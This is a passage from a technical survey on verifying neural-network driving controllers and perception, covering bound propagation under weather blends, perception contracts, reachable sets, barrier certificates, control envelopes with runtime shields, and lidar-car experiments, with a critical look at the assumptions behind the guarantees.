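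They then applied CROWN, the bound-propagation method from the previous section, at 133 positions on the arterial, about 14 m apart. They split the range of $s$ into 16 pieces at each position and bounded each piece separately. With only four pieces, the bound for one case had come out at 1.07 times the tolerance. At each position $p$, the quantity of interest is the deviation $\Delta_p(s)$, the difference between the network's steering on the blended image and its steering on the clear one. A network passes if its average deviation over the route stays within the tolerance, whatever the strength at each position:

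$$\left|\frac{1}{133}\sum_{p=1}^{133} \Delta_p(s_p)\right| \le 0.0120 \quad \text{for all } s_1, \dots, s_{133} \text{ from 0 to 1}$$

They also drove every network in every condition, with three laps per case. In clear weather all four networks stayed in their lanes, and the verifier passes them automatically because the deviation from the clear image is zero. The other twelve cases are informative:

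| Road | Trained on | Condition | Largest distance from lane centre | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | clear only | fog | 0.40 m | certified |
| Highway | clear only | night | left lane | not certified |
| Highway | clear only | low sun | left lane | not certified |
| Highway | all four | fog | 0.11 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | night | 0.26 m | certified |
| Highway | all four | low sun | 0.16 m | certified |
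| Arterial | clear only | fog | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | night | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | clear only | low sun | left lane | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | fog | 0.59 m | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | night | 0.30 m | not certified |
| Arterial | all four | low sun | 0.67 m | certified |

No certified network left its lane, and the verifier's results matched the driving in ten of the twelve cases. The six highway cases are weaker evidence than they appear because the time constant came from that road. On the arterial, the verifier's results were a poor guide to the margin of safety. It certified a network in low sun, when the car used its entire lane budget, but did not certify the same network at night, when the car had more than half of its budget left.

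### Did the failure lie between the test cases?

In the study's main result, the arterial network trained only on clear images had an average steering deviation of 0.69 of the tolerance in full-strength fog, but 1.01, just over the limit, at strength 0.41. In low sun, the deviation was 0.37 at full strength and 1.87 at strength 0.60. A verifier that checked only full strength would have passed both cases, yet the car left its lane on every lap in both conditions. Ghalan and colleagues conclude that the failure lay between the test cases.

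That conclusion doesn't follow from the laps. The car drove them with the rendered fog at full strength, so an ordinary driving test was enough to find the failure. The deviation at strength 0.41 cannot by itself explain why the car left its lane at strength 1. The figure of 0.69 shows a weakness in the criterion, which would have passed the condition in which the car failed.

One possible reason is that the criterion averages over the whole route, while the tolerance comes from an error that lasts 1.85 seconds, during which the car travels about 17 m. A deviation of five times the tolerance at ten positions in a row, with none elsewhere, would average only 0.38 but could easily put the car in the next lane. Errors to the left on one bend can also cancel errors to the right on another. Ghalan and colleagues first judged each network by its worst image, but this rejected networks that drove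 well. An average over a short stretch of road would fit the tolerance's derivation better, but it would need positions much closer together than 14 m.

The car may also have had less room than calculated, because the tolerance is for a car that starts in the centre of its lane, and this network strayed up to 0.42 m from the centre even in clear weather. Where it strays that far, only 0.25 m of the tolerance remains for errors caused by fog. Once those errors move the car off its usual path, the camera records views that the verification did not cover.

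The fog result also depends on the fitted time constant $T$. The tolerance is inversely proportional to $T^2$, so if $T$ were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85, the deviation would fall from 1.01 to 0.99 and no single strength of fog would exceed the limit. The low-sun result is much less sensitive. Its deviation would still be 1.23 at 1.5 seconds, a typical human reaction time that Ghalan and colleagues mention to support their choice of $T$.

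The reason is clearer for the two cases in which the verifier rejected a network that drove successfully. For the arterial network trained on all four conditions, no single strength of fog or night exceeded the tolerance. But the verifier's criterion lets the strength change at every position, and Ghalan and colleagues found sequences of strengths that pushed the average to 1.18 times the tolerance in fog and 1.21 times at night. These are real violations of the specification, so a better verifier would still find them. However, the car is very unlikely to meet fog that thickens and thins every 14 m in the worst possible pattern.

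Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 positions give $10^{133}$ combinations, far too many to drive or sample. For this criterion, though, an engineer can find the worst combination by running the network on 1,330 images, ten per position, because the average is largest when each position's deviation is as large as possible. The proof's advantage over this test is that it also covers the strengths between those ten.

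A blend of two images isn't necessarily an image of milder weather, either. In the formula above, a fog with $\beta = 0.05$ per metre replaces 63 percent of the light from an object 20 m away and 99 percent at 100 m. A half-strength blend replaces 32 percent and 50 percent. A real, thinner fog that replaced 32 percent at 20 m would replace 85 percent at 100 m, so the blend shows distant cars far too clearly. The night images have a similar problem because CARLA switches on the car's headlights after sunset, so a half-strength blend shows the headlights at half brightness while the road is still partly sunlit.

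Nobody has yet tested the network by having it drive on images blended at intermediate strengths. Ghalan and colleagues plan to do this with an experiment that is simple in principle. They would render both images at every moment of a lap, blend them at strength 0.41, and give the result to the network. A second lap in the simulator's own lighter fog would show whether the blend is a fair substitute for it.

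### Models of the camera

A blend covers only the positions where somebody rendered two images. To cover every position, a verifier needs a function that turns any position and lighting into an image. The simulator is such a function, and *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) proposed verifying perception over everything a simulator could generate. Simulators are too complicated for most verifiers, so later work usually replaces them with a small network trained to imitate the camera.

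*Generate and Verify* (2020) uses a network that takes a description of the scene, such as an object's position, and produces a picture. Its output feeds into the perception network, so the combined network's inputs are a few meaningful numbers. An interval of positions represents infinitely many images, and a counterexample is a position whose picture an engineer can look at. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) applied the idea to an aircraft taxiing down a runway, and *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applied it to a car's emergency braking.

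Both used generative adversarial networks (GANs), which take random numbers as extra inputs so that one position can produce many pictures. Those numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can tell whether a proof that covers values from −0.01 to 0.01 covers an overcast afternoon. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) points out that the random inputs are meant to make pictures diverse, whereas verification requires a tight set of physically possible ones. A model without random inputs avoids this conflict but produces only one picture per position, which leaves out changes in the light.

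In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) replaced the random numbers with the height of the sun, from 0 to 90 degrees. They trained a model with 28,591 weights on images from 150 simulated drives towards a stationary obstacle. They divided the starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and checked whether an emergency braking system would stop in time, allowing the sun to be at any height in that range at every step. They proved 4,677 cells safe and found a crash in 3,498. The other 1,825 were unresolved, nearly all because the analysis had not reached them.

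Most of the crashes provide little information about the camera, because with the braking power that Akinwande and colleagues assume, even full braking from the first moment could not prevent a crash in about 32 percent of the starting combinations.

The proofs apply to the model's pictures, which differ noticeably from the simulator's. On images held back from training, the root-mean-square pixel error was 0.118, lower than the 0.191 of the GAN that the model replaced but twice the largest change in the traffic-sign benchmark. Real frames may fall outside the set that the proof covers, and Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects their model to the camera. Their pictures are also only 32 by 32 pixels and don't include fog, rain or night. To make the colour version easier to verify, they replaced the original perception network with a simpler one, which increased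 the average error in distance estimates from 0.17 m to 0.38 m.

For a few objects, engineers can derive the camera model from geometry instead of training it. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) starts with the exact shape of a flat object such as a stop sign. The standard equations for a pinhole camera give the position of each corner in the image, and the model fills in the pixels between them. The paper uses this model to train networks that estimate where the camera is relative to the sign, with a proven limit on the error. The limit holds if the whole sign is visible, the image is pure black and white, and the real image differs from the ideal one in at most a set number of pixels. The tests included real images from an event camera, a sensor that records changes in brightness. The method cannot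 produce such a model for a pedestrian, who has no fixed outline.

*Abstract Rendering* (2025) starts from a three-dimensional reconstruction of a real place, made of many soft coloured blobs called Gaussian splats. For a continuous range of camera positions, it calculates the darkest and brightest value that each pixel can take. An engineer could use this to prove that an object stays out of view throughout a camera movement. The result depends on how accurate the reconstruction is. Because the limits are set separately for each pixel, they also allow images that no single camera position would produce.

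### Bounding the error of perception

A perception contract limits how far the perception module's output may be from the truth. Engineers prove that the rest of the system is safe for any error within that limit, so the proof does not need a description of the images.

For example, the braking network with a weight of −1.5 outputs a command of at least 0.5 for every reported gap up to 43.3 m, while the requirement covers true gaps up to 40 m. The requirement therefore holds as long as perception never overstates the gap by more than 3.3 m, and proving this doesn't require a description of the pixels.

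In general, let $q$ be the true state of the car and its surroundings, $e$ the weather and lighting, and $h(q, e)$ the output of perception. The contract $M(q)$ is the set of outputs allowed in state $q$. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the car should never leave, and $F(q, y)$ the next state if the controller receives the output $y$. The contract must meet two conditions:

$$\text{Correctness:}\quad \forall q \in R,\; \forall y \in M(q):\;\; F(q, y) \in R$$

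$$\text{Conformance:}\quad \forall q \in R,\; \forall e \in E:\;\; h(q, e) \in M(q)$$

Engineers can often prove correctness, because it involves only the controller and the car's motion. Conformance is a claim about every image in the set of conditions $E$, so proving it raises the original problem again. Researchers usually test it on data instead. In *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, Hsieh, Li and colleagues accept this compromise because they don't expect a full proof about perception to be possible in the foreseeable future. In *Perception Contracts for Safety of ML-Enabled Systems*, Astorga, Hsieh and colleagues (2023) report that their contracts for a lane-tracking electric vehicle and a crop-following robot held up well on new test images, which is encouraging but is still evidence from samples.

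In a CARLA experiment, a car became unsafe when conformance failed. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) describes a car that follows another vehicle and keeps to its lane, using two standard networks to detect the vehicle and the lane. The experiment combined three tracks, three controllers and six kinds of weather into 54 scenarios. The car was safe in all of them with perfect information, but with the learned perception it was unsafe in 45, which were all the scenarios with fog and rain.

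Miao and colleagues then used a contract in reverse while the car was driving. They estimated the set of true states that could have produced each perception output, and had the controller respond to the most dangerous state in that set. If perception reports a gap of 30 m and the true gap could be from 24 to 33 m, the car behaves as if the gap were 24 m. They proved that this keeps the car safe if the contract conforms.

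The contract, learned from about 5,000 examples, contained the true state in 91.2 percent of the test data. The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios safe and lengthened the drives by only 2.8 percent on average. In the other 12, the logs showed that the true state had fallen outside the estimated set, so the theorem's assumption was false and its guarantee did not apply. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2024) builds sets that contain the true state with high probability, which makes the assumption statistical instead of absolute.

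Contracts can also help engineers choose an ODD. If perception errors in some condition are too large for any contract that keeps the system safe, the condition belongs outside the ODD until perception improves. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) identified a sun low on the horizon as such a risk for an aircraft's automatic landing system. Li, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Lyapunov Perception Contracts for Operating Design Domains*, search for the whole range of conditions in which a landing system remains stable, using rendered images and pictures from Google Earth. Their method requires a finite list of parameters that describes the environment, such as the direction and strength of the light. No such list is complete for public roads, where a camera may also have dirt on its lens or encounter unfamiliar vehicles and people in costumes.

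## Proving that the controller and the car together stay safe

The braking network with a weight of −1.5 meets its specification for every gap up to 40 m, but a car that is going too fast will still crash. To find the highest safe speed, suppose that a command of 1 slows the car by 8 m/s², that smaller commands slow it in proportion, and that the car first detects a stationary vehicle 40 m ahead. Adding up the braking over those 40 m, with $g$ for the gap in metres, gives

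$$\int_0^{40} 8\, b(g/100)\; dg = 266\ \text{m}^2/\text{s}^2$$

The car can stop if $v^2/2$ is no larger than this, so it can stop from speeds up to 23 m/s. Starting at 20 m/s, it stops with about 8 m to spare, but starting at 25 m/s, it hits the vehicle at almost 10 m/s.

Ruling out such a crash requires a proof about the closed loop. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, distinguish proofs that cover a limited time from proofs that cover unlimited time. They consider a limit of a few seconds too short for adaptive cruise control, because its safety should not depend on how long the trip is.

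### Reachable sets

The most direct method follows all possible drives at once. A tool starts with a set of states, such as every gap from 79 to 100 m combined with every speed from 30 to 30.2 m/s. It bounds the commands that the network can give anywhere in that set, with the same techniques used to verify a network alone. It then uses the equations of motion to calculate every state the car could be in until the next command. It checks this reachable set for unsafe states and repeats these steps from the states the car could be in when the next command is given. If no reachable set contains an unsafe state, the car is safe up to the last step.

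As with a network's outputs, tools usually calculate a larger set that contains the exact one. In a closed loop, the excess carries over into the next step and can grow. Suppose a car starts within 0.2 m of the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller removes half of the remaining offset. A tool that uses plain intervals finds an offset between −0.2 and 0.2 m and a correction between −0.1 and 0.1 m, and adds them to get −0.3 to 0.3 m. The range grows because the tool doesn't account for the correction always pointing back towards the centre.

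| Step | True largest offset | Interval estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 m | 0.2 m |
| 1 | 0.1 m | 0.3 m |
| 3 | 0.025 m | 0.675 m |
| 5 | 0.006 m | 1.5 m |
| 10 | 0.0002 m | 11.5 m |

By the third step, the estimate exceeds the 0.668 m of room that the car had in the CARLA steering study. Practical tools limit this growth by writing each new state as a formula in terms of the starting state, much as CROWN does for the neurons inside a network. Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces also helps, but it requires more computation.

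Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four tools on 12 control tasks, the same tasks as in 2025. The tools proved and refuted essentially the same properties as the year before. This selection shows how long the proofs took:

| Task | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
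| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 6 s | 6.9 min | 2.2 min | no proof |
| Quadrotor | 5 s | 33 s | 58 min | no proof |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | no proof | no result | no proof |

The fourth tool, immrax, proved the cruise-control property in 0.12 s, but for a slightly different system in which the network updates its command continuously. This difference can change whether a system meets its specification. In a single-pendulum task, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification when it updates every 0.05 s, while immrax found a violation under continuous control.

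For the robot, CORA needed almost 7 minutes to complete the proof with the ordinary controller but about 2 seconds with a robustly trained one. In robust training, the developers updated the weights using whole sets of uncertain states instead of single states. In the docking task, CORA's simulations looked stable, but its reachable set grew uncontrollably. JuliaReach could prove the property only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the safety condition, which limits speed by a nonlinear function of distance.

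All the controllers are small, with at most a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The cruise-control network has five layers of 20 neurons. In its task, the car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and slows at roughly 2 m/s². The following car starts at about 30 m/s and must stay back at least 10 m plus the distance it travels in 1.4 seconds, which is about 52 m in total at that speed.

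This task is a weak test of whether the network brakes well. Under the benchmark's equations, a following car that ignored the car ahead and held its speed would still be about 67 m behind after 5 seconds, when the proof ends. It would come too close only after about 6.6 seconds. The proof does rule out that the network accelerates into the gap.

A reachable set can also give a guarantee without a time limit. If the set after some step fits inside the starting set, the system will never leave the states already checked. Teuber and colleagues report that approximation errors kept current closed-loop tools from giving such guarantees in their case studies.

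### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate separates the states the car can reach from the unsafe ones, without calculating where the car is at each moment. It is a function $B$ of the state that meets three conditions:

1. $B \le 0$ in every starting state.
2. $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
3. $B$ never increases while the system runs.

Since $B$ starts at or below zero and never rises, the system can never enter an unsafe state. This guarantee has no time limit because none of the conditions depends on how long the system has been running.

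The braking network has a simple certificate. For gaps up to 40 m its command is at least 0.5, so the car slows by at least 4 m/s². Let $g$ be the gap to a stationary vehicle and $v$ the car's speed, and take the stopping distance minus the gap:

$$B(g, v) = \frac{v^2}{8} - g$$

In a collision the gap is zero and the car is still moving, so $B$ is positive. The gap shrinks at rate $v$ and the speed falls by at least 4 m/s every second, which gives

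$$\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{v}{4}\cdot\frac{dv}{dt} - \frac{dg}{dt} \;\le\; \frac{v}{4}\cdot(-4) + v = 0$$

The car is therefore safe from any starting state with $v^2/8 \le g$. At a gap of 40 m, this covers speeds up to 17.9 m/s. The limit is lower than the true 23 m/s because the certificate relies only on the command being at least 0.5, whereas the network brakes harder as the gap closes. For example, a start at 20 m/s at this gap is safe but fails the test.

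Here the property of the network helps prove that the drive is safe, but only together with a function that links commands to speed and distance. Finding such a function is the hard part. Researchers have trained a second network to serve as $B$ and then tried to verify the three conditions. In continuous time, the third condition multiplies the slope of $B$ by the equations of motion. The result is usually nonlinear, but most network verifiers can handle only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues, whose own method competes with this one, wrote in 2024 that such verification had not scaled beyond simple linear controllers.

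### Control envelopes

A control envelope is a rule that lists every command permitted in each state, instead of choosing one. Engineers prove once that any controller obeying the rule is safe, then check whether a particular network obeys it. The proofs often use differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems in which a computer makes decisions at separate moments while a vehicle moves continuously.

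Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, introduce the logic with a deliberately unrealistic car. It moves along a line, its position $p$ must stay positive, and its controller sets the velocity $v$ directly, at least once every $T$ seconds. The safety claim is

$$T>0 \wedge p>0 \;\rightarrow\; \big[\big(v := *;\; ?(p+Tv>0);\; t:=0;\; \{p'=v,\; t'=1 \;\&\; t\le T\}\big)^*\big]\; p>0$$

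The part $v := *$ picks any velocity, and the test after the question mark discards those that would bring $p$ to zero or below within $T$ seconds. The part in braces moves the car at the chosen velocity for up to $T$ seconds. The outer star repeats these steps any number of times, and the square brackets mean that $p > 0$ must hold after every possible run.

The proof only has to cover one round. If $p$ is positive at the start, the test ensures that $p + Tv$ is positive too. The car moves in a straight line between these two positions, so $p$ stays positive throughout, and the next round starts with $p > 0$. A condition that every round preserves, such as $p > 0$, is called an invariant. KeYmaera X, the theorem prover in the paper's title, checks such arguments mechanically.

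A tool named ModelPlex turns a proved envelope into an arithmetic test on the current state and the proposed command. Teuber and colleagues showed that the unlimited guarantee carries over to a network $f$ if

$$\forall q:\; \text{Inv}(q) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Allowed}(q, f(q))$$

Here $q$ is the state, Inv is the invariant and Allowed is ModelPlex's test. For the unrealistic car, the network must satisfy $p + T f(p) > 0$ whenever $p > 0$. This is a property of a single network output, like the 0.5 requirement on the braking network. Proving it shows that the car stays safe for the whole drive, because every allowed command keeps the invariant true. For real cars the test contains squared speeds, so Teuber and colleagues also built a verifier that handles polynomial conditions. It replaces them with linear approximations where it can and reasons exactly about possible counterexamples.

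### A safe following distance

Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope for two cars on a single straight lane. For a car following another, the danger is that the front car brakes as hard as it can. Let $v_r$ and $v_f$ be the speeds of the rear and front cars, $L$ the length of each, $d_r$ the braking that the rear car can always achieve, and $d_f$ the hardest braking of which the front car is capable. If the rear car is already braking, the difference $D$ between their positions must satisfy

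$$D > L + \frac{v_r^2}{2d_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2d_f}$$

The two fractions are the cars' stopping distances. If both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, the rear car needs 40 m to stop at the guaranteed braking of 5 m/s², and the front car needs 25 m at the worst-case braking of 8 m/s². With a car length of 5 m, their positions must therefore differ by more than $5 + 40 - 25 = 20$ m.

If the cars are not already touching, checking their final positions is enough. Because $d_f$ is at least as large as $d_r$, the gap cannot widen again once it starts to narrow, so it is smallest at the start or at the end.

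A controller that chooses another acceleration $a$ may be stuck with it for up to $T$ seconds before it can brake. If the car is still moving by then, the right-hand side grows by

$$\left(\frac{a}{d_r} + 1\right)\left(v_r T + \frac{a T^2}{2}\right)$$

The second bracket is the distance covered in that time, and the first allows for the change in stopping distance. With $a = 0$ and $T = 1$ s, the extra term is 20 m.

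| What the rear car does for the next second | Guaranteed braking | Required difference in position |
|---|---|---|
| Brakes | 5 m/s² | more than 20 m |
| Holds its speed | 5 m/s² | more than 40 m |
| Accelerates at 2 m/s² | 5 m/s² | more than 49.4 m |
| Holds its speed | 4 m/s² | more than 50 m |

At 45 m, the envelope permits braking or holding speed but not accelerating at 2 m/s². At 30 m, it permits only braking that is strong enough. If no other choice passes, the proved controller brakes.

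The theorem is that if the rear car starts far enough behind to satisfy the braking condition, and its controller stays within the envelope, the cars never collide, however long they drive. Reaction time may vary as long as it stays below $T$, and braking may vary as long as $d_r$ is always available. KeYmaera X completed this proof in about 15 seconds. A matching theorem covers the car in front, which avoids a collision from behind by accelerating.

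### What verification found in two highway networks

Prebet and colleagues took the driving task from the ABZ 2025 conference case study, which came with a written specification and an open-source simulator, highway-env. The network receives the positions and speeds of up to five cars and scores three actions: brake, idle (hold speed) and accelerate. The software carries out the action with the highest score.

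They trained a network in the simulator and checked it against the envelope for two cars. The verifier, NCubeV, took 3.6 hours and returned 14,917 counterexample regions, each a set of inputs for which the network's action falls outside the envelope. Such an action doesn't always lead to a crash, because the front car may not brake, so they ran simulations from inputs in these regions. The simulations produced 538 crashes in the simulator's normal traffic and 3,593 when the front car made an emergency stop. Braking could have avoided all 538 crashes in normal traffic.

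They also tested the network from 1,000 randomly chosen starting states in which a safe controller could still avoid a crash. The front car braked hard, and the network's car had only the guaranteed minimum of braking. The network had driven flawlessly in the traffic it had trained on, but it crashed in 996 of these runs.

The training conditions explain much of this. The simulator controlled other cars with the Intelligent Driver Model, a model developed to study congestion, in which the front car rarely brakes hard. The simulator also gave the network's car maximum braking at all times, although the specification allows less. A third likely cause is that training started from only a small part of the permitted states.

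In a second attempt, Prebet and colleagues made cars start emergency stops with a probability of 15 percent at each control step, and chose 80 percent of the starting states from those where safety was still possible. They trained for longer, used a smaller network with two layers of 16 neurons, and simplified the task by assuming that the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s². The retrained network had no crashes in 1,000 test runs against a braking car.

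Verification still found 11,059 counterexample regions, where none of the 1,000 successful runs had started. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 when the front car braked.

The number of regions does not measure danger, because a region can be tiny and the verifier does not calculate how often a car would enter it. The totals for the two networks aren't directly comparable either, because Prebet and colleagues checked the original network with two cars and the retrained one with two to five. The crashes are stronger evidence, since each is a simulated drive that an engineer can replay. They show that a set of random tests that found no failures had missed thousands of them, but not how common those failures would be in traffic.

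### How a monitor and a shield prevent crashes

An unsafe network can still drive the car if another program checks its actions. Prebet and colleagues tried two such programs with the original network, both using the test from ModelPlex. One, a monitor based on a method called VeriPhy, checks the network's preferred action and brakes if that action fails. The other, a shield, checks every action and picks the highest-scoring one that passes.

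Suppose the positions differ by 45 m under the conditions in the table above, and the network scores accelerating at 0.6, holding speed at 0.3 and braking at 0.1. Accelerating at 2 m/s² fails the test because it needs more than 49.4 m. The monitor therefore brakes, while the shield holds speed, which needs only 40 m. The shield's choice stays closer to the network's scores, and the shield needs no access to the network's weights.

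Neither version crashed in the 1,000 runs against a braking car, a test that had previously produced 996 crashes. The average reward, the simulator's score for driving well, rose from 5.44 to 16.47 with either version. The shield held speed in 6.3 percent of time steps, while the monitor never did.

The shield normally also checks whether the surroundings behave as the model assumes, because its guarantee depends on that. The simulator departed from the model so often that this check would have switched the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore checked only whether the current state satisfied the invariant, and they relaxed the speed limits because the simulator sometimes produced speeds outside the permitted range. Their monitor was a Python program and lacked VeriPhy's proof that the final machine code is correct. The theorem applies to the mathematical model, so the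 absence of crashes in these runs is partly a test result and does not follow from the theorem alone.

### Where the model and the simulator disagreed

The networks that came with the case study could not be checked against the envelope because their "brake" action did not always slow the car. In the specification, braking always slows a moving car. In the simulator's configuration, "brake" lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller then adjusted the car's speed towards that target. A car travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s would therefore respond to "brake" by accelerating towards 15 m/s. So Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct acceleration commands and trained their own networks.

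Replaying the retrained network's crashes with the car braking as hard as it could from the start revealed another disagreement. Under the theorem, this braking is safe, yet the car still crashed in 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 with a braking front car.

The cause was the simulator's time step. A simulator using the Euler method holds the speed constant during each step and then updates it. With 10 steps per second, a car braking at 5 m/s² from 20 m/s travels for the first 0.1 seconds at the full 20 m/s, the next 0.1 seconds at 19.5 m/s, and so on. It covers 41 m before stopping instead of the correct 40 m. If the obstacle is 40.5 m away, the simulated car hits it, although a real car would stop in time. With 100 steps per second, the stopping distance is 40.1 m, so the simulated car also stops in time.

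Prebet and colleagues confirmed that finer steps removed these crashes. Crashes that the network itself had caused almost always remained, so coarse time steps do not account for them. They conclude that highway-env, as it stands, is not a reliable basis for training safe networks. They trained only two small networks, but the wrongly defined brake action and the coarse steps would affect anyone who uses those settings.

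They generally treated the model as correct and the simulator as wrong, because the written specification matched the model. Without a specification, an engineer would have to find out whether the model or the simulator matches the car.

### A verified racing car on real hardware

In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) tested verified networks on a real one-tenth-scale car. The car drove along hallways with right-angled turns and measured its distance from the walls with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser rays. A network turned these distances directly into steering commands. The throttle stayed constant, giving a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

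Proving anything about this car requires models of both its motion and its lidar. Given the car's position and heading, geometry determines which wall each ray hits and how far away it is. The tool Verisig then calculated reachable sets for the first 7 seconds, which took the car through one turn. The car could start anywhere in a range 20 cm wide and had to stay at least 0.3 m from the walls.

Adding lidar rays quickly made verification harder, because when the car's position is uncertain, a ray may hit either of two walls and Verisig has to follow both possibilities. A full scan has 1,081 rays. With 21 rays, Verisig verified seven of 12 networks. With 41, it nearly verified one network, but two of the 100 pieces of the starting range did not finish within 24 hours. With 61, it verified none. Verisig spent only about a tenth of its running time on the network and most of the rest on the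 car and its lidar.

Ivanov and colleagues then drove the car with each of the 12 networks that used 21 rays, ten times with most reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and ten times with them exposed:

| Networks | Runs without a crash, surfaces covered | Runs without a crash, surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven verified | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five not verified | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

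With the shiny surfaces exposed, two of the verified networks crashed often, one in all ten of its runs and the other in eight of ten. When a ray reflects off a shiny surface, the lidar reports that nothing is there, so the network may steer towards a wall. The proofs assumed that every ray returns the correct distance, so they don't cover these faults. Covering the surfaces did not remove every such fault, and lidar faults also caused the crashes that still occurred.

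When the surfaces were covered, the verified networks avoided a crash in 91 percent of runs and the five unverified networks in 90 percent. These results don't show the strong correlation between verification and safe driving that Ivanov and colleagues describe for those runs. The unverified networks were not necessarily unsafe, since a network may lack a proof only because the verification tool ran out of time or crashed.

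The difficulty of the proof was more informative. Verisig had to divide the starting range into pieces 0.2 cm wide for the two networks that did so badly. Pieces 0.5 cm wide were enough for the other five verified networks, each of which succeeded in nine of ten runs with the surfaces exposed. Needing smaller pieces suggests that a network reacts strongly to small changes in its input. The training method may also explain the difference, since both poor performers were trained with an older algorithm and the other five with its successor.

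The failures also appeared in simulation when Ivanov and colleagues removed five rays near the turn. One of the two poor performers then stayed safe in only 24 percent of runs. The researchers tried to train a network that could handle the missing rays but did not succeed with the algorithms they had.

### What the guarantee assumes

A proof about a model becomes a guarantee about a car only if the assumptions connecting them are true. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, write this as

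$$(m, x \models \hat{G}) \;\wedge\; (u \models A) \;\Rightarrow\; (w, e \models G)$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". A proof shows that the model $m$, with design data $x$, satisfies the property $\hat{G}$. The real system $w$ in its environment $e$ satisfies the corresponding property $G$ if the assumptions $A$ hold for the combination $u$ of model, data, system and environment.

For a car with a learned controller, the assumptions include the following:

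- The drive starts in a state that the proof covers. If another car merges so that the positions differ by only 15 m in the example above, the required 20 m is already lost, and the theorem no longer applies.
- The equations describe how the car moves. The highway model has no bends or hills, and the racing-car model ignores sideways slip.
- The brakes, engine and steering deliver what the model promises, on worn tyres and wet roads too.
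- Other road users stay within the limits set for them. In the highway proof, the other car never reverses or changes lane, and there are no pedestrians.
- The sensors and the perception software report the true state, or err by no more than a stated amount.
- The controller runs on time, including when its computer is busy.
- The installed software matches the verified version. The highway proof assumes that the program around the network converts its scores into the right acceleration, and both the verifier and the theorem prover must be free of relevant bugs.
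- For a reachable set with a time limit, nothing beyond that limit matters.

Engineers can turn some of these into a larger safety margin. In the following-distance example, a car that may hold its speed for a second needs a difference of more than 40 m. Changing one assumption at a time gives:

| Changed assumption | Required measured difference |
|---|---|
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² instead of 8 | 45 m |
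| The sensors may overstate the distance by 2 m and the front car's speed by 1 m/s | 44.4 m |
| The controller may take 1.5 s to react instead of 1 s | 50 m |
| The rear car's guaranteed braking is 4 m/s² instead of 5 | 50 m |

A larger safety gap protects against worse cases but leaves more room for other cars to cut in. No gap is large enough to protect against a sensor that completely fails to detect a wall.

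Research papers seldom state assumptions about sensors. Li and colleagues collected 423 assumptions from 104 papers on control, verification and run-time checks, published between 2014 and 2024, and labeled each with one or more types. Assumptions about the mathematical model made up 53.8 percent of the labels, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5 percent. Assumptions about perception were even rarer in support of safety claims than in support of performance claims. Li and colleagues chose the papers partly for variety, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field, but they match what went wrong in the hallway. A monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can check some assumptions during a drive, and engineers have to support the others with measurements from real cars and roads.

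## Getting evidence where a proof is out of reach

Engineers need weaker evidence than a proof when a network is too large for a verifier, when nobody can write the specification, or when a supplier sells a perception module without disclosing its weights. A large end-to-end driving model has the first two problems. In all three cases, engineers can still run the system in a simulator or on the road and count its failures.

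Counting supports a different kind of claim. A guarantee covers every input in a set $S$, whereas a test campaign can only limit how often failures occur when situations arrive at random from some distribution $D$:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\big[\neg P(x, g(x))\big] \le p$$

Here $D$ might be a year of robotaxi trips in Phoenix, or all the scenes that a simulator generates. Engineers no longer need a formula for "every image with a pedestrian", because they only have to judge whether the car hit anyone on each drive. But they still have to specify $D$, and a limit for Phoenix in summer does not apply to Boston in January.

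### Searching for failures

The quickest way to refute a safety claim is to have a program search for a failure. Engineers can use Scenic, a programming language for describing random scenes, to specify which situations to test. A Scenic program might place a parked van 10 to 30 m ahead of the car, put a pedestrian behind the van who walks at 1 to 2 m/s, and pick one of several kinds of weather. Software then samples random scenes from the program, runs each one in a simulator, and checks whether the car kept a safe distance.

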